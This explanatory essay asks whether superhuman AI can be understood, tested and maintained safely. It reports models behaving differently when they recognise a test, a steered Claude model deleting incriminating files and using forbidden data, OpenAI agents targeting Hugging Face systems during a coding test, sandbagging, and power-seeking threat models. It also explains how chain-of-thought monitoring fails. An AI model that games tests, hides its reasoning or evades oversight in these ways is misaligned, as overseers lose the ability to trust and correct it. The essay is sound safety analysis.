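# Can AI systems that outperform humans still be designed, understood and maintained for safety?

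## What does it mean to design, understand and maintain an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by an automatic procedure. The safety of other dangerous machines depends on people who designed the parts, know how the parts work together and can repair them. Nobody designs the working parts of a neural network in that sense. AI systems also outperform the people responsible for them in a growing number of fields, so it is unclear how much of this approach to safety still applies.

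### How a neural network comes about

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers. Layers of units, called neurons, multiply those numbers, add them up and pass the results on, until the last layer gives an output, such as a probability for every word that might come next. The multipliers are the network's parameters, or weights, and they determine whether the same arithmetic produces gibberish or a competent legal letter.

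Before training, people choose the architecture (how many neurons, in what arrangement), the data, and a goal in the form of a formula that scores errors. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out what follows in the simplest case, supervised learning, where each training example comes with its right answer. The architecture fixes a family of possible functions, one for every setting of the weights. Training is a search through that family for the function with the lowest average error:

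$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$ when its weights are $w$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the mismatch. Nobody can calculate the best weights directly, so the usual method is gradient descent. It starts from some initial weights, calculates which way to change each one to reduce the error, moves them all a small step, and repeats. Each step is $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. After training, researchers run the network on a test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of training. If it scores well, they usually put it to use. If not, they change some settings and train again. Nobody needs to know how the network gets its answers to do any of this.

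Language models go through the same loop on a vast scale. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of networks, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the instruction amounts to "Be a bit more like this data point next time", given trillions of times. The data point may be the next word of a web page or, later in training, an answer that a human rater liked. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), about its model Claude, says that the developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

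An engineer can point to each part of a lift, say what it is for and calculate the load it will bear. Steel ropes carry the car, and if it moves too fast, a governor triggers clamps that grip the guide rails. Similarly, every line of aircraft software must link back to a specific requirement under DO-178C, the standard that authorities use to approve it, according to Aerospace Testing International.

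Learned weights break that chain. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that a trained system's intended behaviour comes from data rather than written "shall" statements, and that no one can read a weight as the fulfilment of a requirement. Routine measures of test coverage also lose their meaning. Software testers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised to find what remains untested. In a neural network, every neuron is active to some degree on every input, so a single test case can score 100%.

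People design the architecture, the data, the goal and all the ordinary software around the network, and how well they do it makes a large difference. But these are decisions about the process that produces the trained network. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* contrasts such networks with cars, which engineers can design, assess and fix from the specifications of their components, whereas nobody can break a trained network down into identifiable components.

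### Four things that people call understanding

"Understand" covers several kinds of knowledge, so it can be true both that we understand neural networks and that nobody does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can easily follow, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers also have every weight and operation, which in a sense is a complete description of the network, but they lack a compact account of how it works.

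Suppose a language model, asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, answers "basketball".

Knowing that a network was trained on a great deal of text by gradient descent explains why it probably contains some mechanism for recalling facts about athletes, but not which mechanism it contains.

A person who has asked the model a thousand such questions can also predict its next answer quite well. The weakness of this prediction is that it relies on the model's past answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that predict the results of experiments. An accurate prediction may reflect a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of the training data, and tests on more data of the same kind may not tell these apart. Someone who predicts a model's behaviour from its past behaviour has the same problem, and finds out which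 of the three it was when conditions change.

Explaining the mechanism takes a different kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, which traces behaviour to a network's internal parts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda described one such experiment, called activation patching. Researchers give the model the question about Jordan, then the same question about the baseball player Babe Ruth. They then run the Ruth question again, but replace the activity in one part of the network with the activity from the Jordan run. If the answer switches to basketball, that part carries the fact about Jordan.

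In the last and most demanding sense, understanding a system means being able to answer any question about it. Locating the fact about Jordan is not enough, because other influences also make the word "basketball" more likely. According to Nanda, the name "Jordan" probably raises the odds of "basketball" on its own, as does the fact that basketball is a common sport, and something else keeps the reply in English. Researchers would need to identify all of these influences before they could claim to fully understand even this one answer. Nanda compared this level of understanding to knowing a man so well that one could say he is talking 1% faster than usual because he slept half an hour less.

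Full understanding means knowing a system's mechanism well enough to predict and explain its behaviour on any input, including inputs that nobody has tried. Partial understanding is true and useful knowledge that leaves the rest of the system unexplained. Nobody fully understands an airliner by this standard either, but its parts meet at known places and behave within stated limits, so engineers can predict how the other parts will behave without knowing the grain of the metal in one bracket. With a neural network, nobody can yet say how much of the system a gap in understanding affects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged the difficulty in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which says that the usual techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not carry over readily to AI.

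### What maintenance involves

Maintenance has five steps, and a trained network makes most of them harder.

1. Notice the fault. Inspectors find a cracked fan blade because they know what a sound one looks like. A bad answer from a network stands out only to someone who can tell that it is bad.
2. Find the cause. A mechanic traces a failure to a part. In a network the cause may lie in the data, in the training goal or somewhere among the weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to document the whole path from raw data to finished model so that engineers can trace anomalies, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. Such records give the history of a fault, though not necessarily its mechanism.
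3. Correct it. The mechanic swaps the blade. Developers of a network often have to train it further, which can shift a great many weights at once.
4. Confirm that the correction worked and broke nothing else. EASA already demands an analysis of what needs rechecking when only the hardware or software platform under a model changes. When the weights themselves change, no boundary between parts limits where to look.
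5. Stop the system when needed. This takes a working switch, a person with the authority to use it, and some way of managing while the system is off.

Some steps depend on understanding more than others. People can switch off a machine they don't understand. A lack of understanding does the most harm when they try to find the cause of a fault, and guessing at the cause makes the next two steps less reliable.

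The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. The distinction matters for every repair because a learning system may change after engineers have confirmed that the repair works. For both kinds, the FAA says the AI itself is not accountable, and that its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law puts the responsibility elsewhere.

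### Better than humans at what?

The claim that an AI system outperforms humans makes sense only if it specifies the task and the degree. Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, notes in *If We Succeed* that a search engine has superb memory but cannot plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". Some tasks matter more for safety than others. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reserves the term "advanced capability" for systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, and persuasion.

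*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like power across the board. The column also describes an incident in July, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding test targeted the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The incident left so much evidence that the outside investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". The investigators needed these agents to get through the material but had reason to doubt their results.

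The competence gap is the difference in ability between a system and the people responsible for it, on a given kind of task. Where it is wide, people struggle with the first step of maintenance, because they may not recognise a fault when it is in front of them. (Whether a more capable mind is also hard to predict when its mechanism is known is a separate dispute.)

### Two meanings of "sovereign"

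Governments use "sovereign AI" for systems under national control. In November 2026, India launched its Chariot-1 models, which the company Chariot Artificial Intelligence developed under the government's IndiaAI Mission (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Britain has a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million in funding. The phrase has no settled meaning, as Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) shows. Some governments want every component to be domestic, others only want some leverage over the foreign suppliers they depend on, and companies use the word for running models on their own premises. "State-run AI" is a plainer name for a system that a government owns, commissions or controls.

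In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead defines a sovereign as a system with an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range objectives, whoever owns it. He distinguishes it from three other types: an oracle, which only answers questions; a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next; and a tool, which does not pursue objectives of its own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for a reading group on the book, Bostrom thinks that only a fine line separates genies from sovereigns and that each type could more or less imitate the others. A sovereign can also do ordinary work. The guide includes an AI that holds an office job, and one reader suggested automated trading systems and self-driving cars.

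So a system can fit one sense without fitting the other. A translation program that a ministry owns is state-run but far from a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, while a private fund's trading system may be one.

An open-ended mandate is harder to specify than a bounded task. The rules of Go define winning, but Russell argues that outside such artificial settings there is very little chance of stating human objectives completely and correctly. For example, the right medical treatment depends partly on the wishes of the patient, family, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows all of these at the start. A very capable system given an incomplete objective will pursue it as stated, without regard for what was left out.

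A sovereign is also harder to supervise than a genie. A genie stops after each command, so people can inspect the result. A sovereign pauses only if someone builds that in, and pauses take time. The *Superintelligence 15* guide observes that a daily check might cause little delay, but requiring a person to follow every internal decision would slow the system drastically, perhaps too much for it to compete with less supervised rivals. Previewing the system's plans is of limited help because any summary of a large plan leaves most of it out. If the system has a mistaken model of what people want, and nobody can tell where the mistake lies, the summary will probably omit the detail that would have alarmed them.

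### The ideal, and how its failure could end in catastrophe

Ideally, as an AI system takes on more decisions, its designers' knowledge grows too, so they still fully understand the system and can repair it.

If the knowledge falls behind, the danger builds up in stages. A fault in the weights goes unnoticed because the system does well on everything people have tried. Because of that record, people give it more work, and the staff who used to do the work move on or lose the skill. Russell recalls E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people grow feeble as machines run their civilisation, and calls the slope towards such a future very slippery. Then conditions change and the fault appears, possibly in every copy of the model at once. The engineers cannot find the cause quickly, and by now hospitals or power grids may depend on the system, so switching it off would also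 do harm. The failure becomes a catastrophe because so much depends on the system and correcting it takes so long.

That sequence can occur without a system that resists its operators, but Carlsmith is concerned with systems that do resist. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not act to spread itself. A system that plans ahead and has a faulty objective could have reason to gain power and prevent its own correction, since both would help it reach the objective. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, called the figure highly unstable, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. The estimate excludes harm from systems that merely fail.

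## Could testing make a system safe that nobody understands?

Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain, and the drugs mostly help their patients. If people can make a medicine safe enough without knowing how it works, perhaps they can do the same with a neural network.

Metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and its mechanism is still unclear, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a known mechanism if a drug is safe and shows some efficacy. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found that 49 of the 583 new drugs the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, or about one in twelve, had unclear mechanisms. A known mechanism still helps, because drug makers can sometimes shorten or skip the middle phase of human trials. Understanding how a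 drug works can therefore replace some of the testing it would otherwise need.

Carlsmith thinks that safety generally requires knowing a system well enough to predict its behavior, and that bridges, planes and rockets owe much of their reliability to known physical principles. But he considers it an empirical question how far experiment, rather than understanding, made other technologies safe, and he expects case studies to be revealing.

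Driverless cars are a closer comparison than pills, since they rely on trained networks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance, or about 3 instead of about 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study of older data, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The institute's president said that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

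This is good evidence that a system with trained parts can outperform people at a dangerous task and hurt fewer of them. It is weaker evidence that testing alone made the system safe, because crash counts do not separate the effect of the networks from that of the ordinary engineering around them. Waymo also uses a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence, to decide whether its cars are ready, and treats the mileage as confirmation afterwards.

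### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that testers run a system $n$ times and see no failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes $n$ tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is at most about $3/n$, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the drug causes it in at most about 1 patient in 1,000. A million later patients could still include 1,000 cases, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring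 drugs after approving them.

To show that an AI system fails at most once in a million tasks, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if they see one failure. At a billion tasks a day, a system with that failure rate would fail 1,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy translations, but if each one is a wrong dose or a deleted database, testers would want a far lower rate. Showing that the system fails at most once a day would take about three billion trials without a failure.

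The true failure rate may be much lower than the limit, but testers cannot tell from a clean record of a given length whether a system fails once in ten million tasks or never fails.

The same arithmetic appears in *Driving to Safety*, a study of driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. *Driving to Safety* concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. Even after years of commercial service, Waymo's driverless record is still slightly short of 275 million miles. That record is more than long enough to assess serious injuries,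 because human drivers have a crash of that severity about once every five million miles.

So testing works well for failures that are fairly common and that people can survive while measuring how often they happen. The failures that matter most for catastrophic risk are rare and very harmful, and a feasible amount of testing provides little evidence about them.

### One failure in a billion hours

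Civil aviation faced this problem long before anyone proposed using neural networks in aircraft. Some safety-critical equipment must have a less than one-in-a-billion chance of failing per flight hour. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running, to support that figure.

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot establish such figures for software. They are *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by the British reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The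 wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely use more than ten. Even more testing would be needed in practice, because a single observed failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers usually fix each fault as testing reveals it, so one might hope to measure how quickly the program improves and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to fewer than one in a thousand. On the fitted trend, the program would become reliable enough after 23 fixes. But each successive bug causes failures more rarely and so takes longer to find, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumes that every fix works and introduces no new bugs. Strictly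 speaking, a retrained neural network is a different system from the one that produced the old test record.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their argument and on the aviation software standard of the early 1990s, a predecessor of DO-178C. In their earlier paraphrase of the standard, regulators required a very low failure rate, accepted that nobody could prove the software met it, and certified the software by some other, insufficient method. Littlewood and Strigini thought it would be more honest to deploy such systems while admitting limited confidence in them, to refuse them, or to set a looser target and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that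 engineers can collect about it.

Some AI systems are much easier to test than a flight computer. A flight computer may handle ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour mission contains 360,000 chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day, and testing each input took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to about 16 months. They set this case aside because it hardly ever applies to real-time control. It is closer to the case of a language model that makes a few important decisions a day, since a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel, which makes three million trials practical.

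Someone still has to decide whether each output was right. If a person needs one minute per answer, three million answers take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If each task is a large piece of software that takes an hour to review, they take about 1,500 years. Developers therefore leave most of the marking to programs, often other AI models, and the result is only as reliable as the marker. Littlewood and Strigini had observed by 2011 that cheap computing made very long test runs feasible for conventional software, and that the main doubt had moved to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure for judging the answers. That doubt is larger where a competence gap exists, because a marker that misses a failure records the trial as free of failures.

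### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Both assumptions are doubtful for capable models.

Testers often produce large numbers of trials by rewording a few scenarios. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the next well for the same reason, so a thousand versions may provide little more evidence than a handful of separate trials. Failures in use can also share a cause. A drug's rare side effect tends to strike patients one at a time because patients differ, whereas copies of a model share the same weights. The 1,000 daily failures in the example above could all come from one kind of request that a million people start making on the same day.

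Making tests representative of real use is harder still. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and chance determines which inputs reach them. The failure rate therefore depends on the program's surroundings as well as the program, and it can change when only the surroundings do. A payroll program that mishandles 29 February will pass every test that uses other dates. Testers can at least list the dates, but nobody can list what people will ask of a general-purpose model, and many of its uses appear only after release. Carlsmith adds that a capable system's own actions change the world it works in, and that moving from testing to real use is itself a change, since the system then has more influence. A sufficiently sophisticated system might recognise that change.

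Medicine doesn't have this last problem, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested. Researchers do keep patients and doctors from knowing who received the real drug, because their expectations can affect the outcome.

A system can behave differently under test without human-like cunning. Carlsmith retells a case from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop the organisms in an evolution simulation from replicating too fast. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Soon the simulation was full of organisms that stopped replicating in the test environment and resumed outside it. Ofria then made the test inputs random, and organisms evolved that sped up only some of the time, so some of them passed. The organisms needed no plan for this to happen, because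 the test deleted every fast organism it could detect and left those that were slow or undetected.

Developers who retrain a model until it does well on their tests apply similar pressure. Some of the improvement will be real, but some may come from the model getting better at telling when it is being tested.

### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests that the company ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. One set consisted of 100 made-up situations in which the model had both a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct before an audit. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did something wrong about 11% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did.

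Even with perfect tests, zero failures in 100 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. These tests were far from perfect, because Sonnet 4.5 indicated in more than 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test might not behave well otherwise, so the result doesn't show how Sonnet 4.5 would behave when it didn't think it was being tested.

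So the researchers tried to remove the recognition and run the tests again. They looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent it, and found 14. They found one by giving the model the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario", then the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", and taking the difference in internal activity. They found others among features that an interpretability tool had already picked out, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". They then used a technique called steering to push the model's activity away from one pattern at a time while it worked on the 100 situations.

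All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also brought back bad behaviour, at rates of 1–5% for most of these interventions and 8–9% at the highest. In one situation, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to uncover this, and the assistant could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window, when the system would not log the deletion. The unaltered model refused to delete them. After the researchers suppressed one of the patterns, the model did its routine jobs and deleted the files.

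Any disturbance to a network's internals might make it behave worse, so the researchers also suppressed ten features picked at random. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no bad actions. Recognising tests therefore probably did affect the model's behaviour, but Anthropic could not rule out that some of the test-recognition features also represented something closer to ethical behaviour, or that suppressing them had simply made the model reason less well.

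Results from other tests were more reassuring. In 50 situations that offered a chance to sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved. With suppression, it misbehaved in one or a few of the 50, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On a set about financial crimes, it mentioned a test only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, whatever the researchers suppressed. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, from partway through training, reacted more strongly to the same interventions and in some cases behaved worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that training had improved the model's behaviour, but that evaluation awareness probably accounted for part of the apparent improvement.

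That seems right, within the limits of the data. The experiment shows that the original 0% did not measure how the model would behave when it took a situation to be real. It does not show that the true rate of misbehaviour is 8%, although people often quote the result that way. The 8% figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers adjusted the strength of the interventions to get the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent. Eight cases in 100 are also compatible with anything from about 4% to 15%. The true rate in real use could be higher if the intervention left some of the recognition in place.

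It also bears on whether testing can replace understanding. A purely external test gave a misleading result, which the researchers partly corrected using their incomplete knowledge of the model's internals. Drug testing differs in this respect, because regulators have never had to examine the inside of a pill to judge whether a clinical trial was valid.

The problem seen with Sonnet 4.5 recurred with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for one set of tests on that model, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The tests covered blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, but were all variants of only three basic scenarios. The model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic assumed that it also recognised the variants where it didn't say so. The company therefore no longer trusted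 the results as a guide to real situations.

The same pattern appears at more than one company. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) cites work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and concludes that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. Some also reason about how to respond. A model might, for instance, underperform on a test of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than it is. Apollo Research (May 2026) warned that the problem will become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. The evidence that models recognise tests is solid, but the warning that they will get better at hiding it is a forecast. If it is correct, a drop in how often models remark on being tested could mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the models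 have stopped mentioning what they notice, and testers would need another way to tell which.

### Can people rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Tests show what a model did but not why. The chain of thought may show why, and may do so before the model acts.

The Sonnet 4.5 case shows how useful that can be. The researchers knew their 0% was doubtful largely because the model had written that it was probably in a test. In another experiment, they gave the model user data marked "DO NOT USE" and an incentive to use it. The unaltered model left the data alone. After the researchers suppressed the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, the model wrote that using the data would violate the company's policy but that it would use it anyway for the sake of performance, which would have alerted anyone who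 read the text.

But this method would not have caught the deletion of the student files, because the altered model wrote no reasoning about whether it should delete them. The unaltered model's answer in the same situation is arguably more worrying. It never mentioned a test, yet suppressing the model's recognition of tests changed what the model did. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the recognition had influenced the original answer without appearing in the text.

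*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often such omissions occur. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning presented some other route to the answer.

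These percentages do not carry over directly to dangerous behaviour. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but a long and complicated plan is difficult to carry out without notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and a large group of colleagues from competing AI companies, universities and institutes, builds its case on this difference. It argues that when a task is hard enough that the model must use its written reasoning as working memory, the text has to contain much of the reasoning that matters. The paper calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. It could disappear if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good, if further training makes the text drift away from readable language, or if new designs let models do more of their reasoning internally.

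Written reasoning is therefore much better for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. Operators learn something important if a model writes that it intends to break a rule, but they learn little if it doesn't, least of all about quick decisions that need no working out. Readers also may not see the full text. For Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model summarised any reasoning that ran beyond a certain length, although this affected only a very small minority of cases and developers could ask for the full version.

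There are signs that the opportunity is shrinking. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company acknowledged that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones did. OpenAI said this was unintentional and denied that the model's thinking had moved into a hidden layer. It also disputed a press report that a new technique for improving performance had made the reasoning less transparent. Whatever the cause, a monitor that reads the text has less to read, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become still harder to monitor. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving system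 are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

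## Has any trained neural network been fully explained?

Partial knowledge of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings helped Anthropic correct a misleading test. Full understanding would help far more, and it should be easiest to achieve in very small networks. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of such networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs one simple task, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they "more-or-less" fully understand has 32 parameters. They also worked hard on one with 432 but did not manage to explain it.

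Large language models can do these tasks easily, so ARC considers explaining the small networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model. Other researchers have explained parts of much larger networks by less demanding standards, so the answer depends on what counts as an explanation.

### A network with ten parameters

The networks for finding the second-largest number in a list process the numbers one at a time, using the same weights at every step to update a small memory. They then use the final memory to score each position in the list, and output the position with the highest score. With $d$ neurons in the memory and $n$ numbers in the list, a network needs $d$ weights to bring a new number into the memory, $d^2$ to carry the old memory into the new one, and $nd$ to compute the scores. The total is $d+d^2+nd$ parameters, or 10 for $d=2$ and $n=2$, 32 for $d=4$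 and $n=3$, and 432 for $d=16$ and $n=10$.

At each step the new memory is

$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the number the network has just read, $W^{hh}$ and $W^{hi}$ are weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

The smallest network takes only two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. A tidied version, in which every weight is +1 or −1, shows how it works. We'll call the two neurons A and B.

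1. The network reads the first number, $x_0$. If it is positive, A holds it and B is zero. If it is negative, B holds its size and A is zero. Either way, A − B equals $x_0$.
2. The network reads the second number, $x_1$. A becomes $x_1-x_0$, or zero if that is negative. B becomes $x_0-x_1$, or zero if that is negative.
3. The first position scores A − B and the second scores B − A.

For the list 3, 5, the memory is (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

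Gradient descent found nearly the same solution, but with untidy weights. When one input number is clearly larger, the untidiness makes no difference, because only one neuron is active at the end and it raises the right answer's score relative to the other. When the input numbers are nearly equal, both neurons stay active and push the scores in opposite directions, so the difference between the scores is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that ARC's researchers could calculate from the weights. The network would always be right if $a_0$ and $a_1$ were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. It therefore goes wrong only when the input numbers are almost the same, which happens for about 1 random pair in $2\pi\times 2{,}048$, or 1 in 13,000. The error rate ARC measured by running the network is very close to that.

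ARC could then correct the fault with the tidied weights, which remove the imbalance and make the network right every time. An engineer would recognise this as ordinary maintenance, because the researchers traced the errors to particular parts and knew what to change.

### How to test an explanation

An explanation of what each neuron does can sound convincing and still leave out something important. ARC's researchers therefore try to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights alone, without running it on any examples, and then compare the estimate with the network's actual accuracy.

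Estimates of this kind can be very crude. Someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions might guess that it is right 10% of the time. ARC compares explanations with random sampling, which means running the network on random lists and counting the right answers. A good explanation should give an estimate at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of calculations gave the error rate to within 1 part in 13,000, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match that.

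The ban on examples is strict. According to Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, researchers may never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also covers a network's parts, so if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the researcher may not conclude that they generally do. The rule is meant to deal with a system that behaves well whenever people are watching. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates that obey the rule.

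ARC has a harder test for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, so a fact that had a 50% chance of being true carries one bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance carries 11. ARC adds up the surprise in every fact that an explanation relies on, plus whatever surprise remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. The network counts as fully understood if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training did to arrive at its weights.

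For the ten-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ where one number is clearly larger took 4. Accounting for the near-equality of $a_0$ and $a_1$ took another 22, because it occurs separately for positive and negative numbers, bringing the total to about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches what training had to select, since training probably had to push $a_0$ and $a_1$ together.

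### Why the explanation stops working at 432 parameters

ARC explained the smallest network by brute force. Depending on which neurons are active, the network follows one of six simple formulas, and the researchers checked each one. But the number of formulas can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, 16 neurons that can each be on or off at each of ten steps have $2^{160}$ possible combinations. Most never occur, but a list of those that do could still take up far more information than the network's weights, which would make it useless as an explanation.

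The 32-parameter network is already too deep for brute force alone. ARC's researchers saved work by finding approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several cases. The network is 98.5% accurate, and their method estimated that accuracy about as well as sampling did with the same amount of computation. They are less sure that they fully understand this network than the smallest one, but they learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

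Some neurons in the 432-parameter network, which is right 95.3% of the time, have a recognisable function. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum, or zero if it doesn't. Three more compare the latest number with the largest in the list, in two cases after leaving out one of the other recent numbers.

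A sensible way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn and check the largest of the rest. In the list 4, 9, 7, the largest number is 9. Leaving out the 4 doesn't change that, but leaving out the 9 lowers the largest to 7, so 7 is the second-largest. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that does this for each position in a list of ten numbers, and it is right 99% of the time.

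But their network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained one can't be doing quite the same thing. Most of its other 11 neurons have too many strong connections for the researchers to separate their functions. The descriptions of the five are also only approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated. Nobody at ARC could use this knowledge to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. The understanding is partial, because even if everything the researchers found is true, they cannot explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90%.

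### Attempts since then

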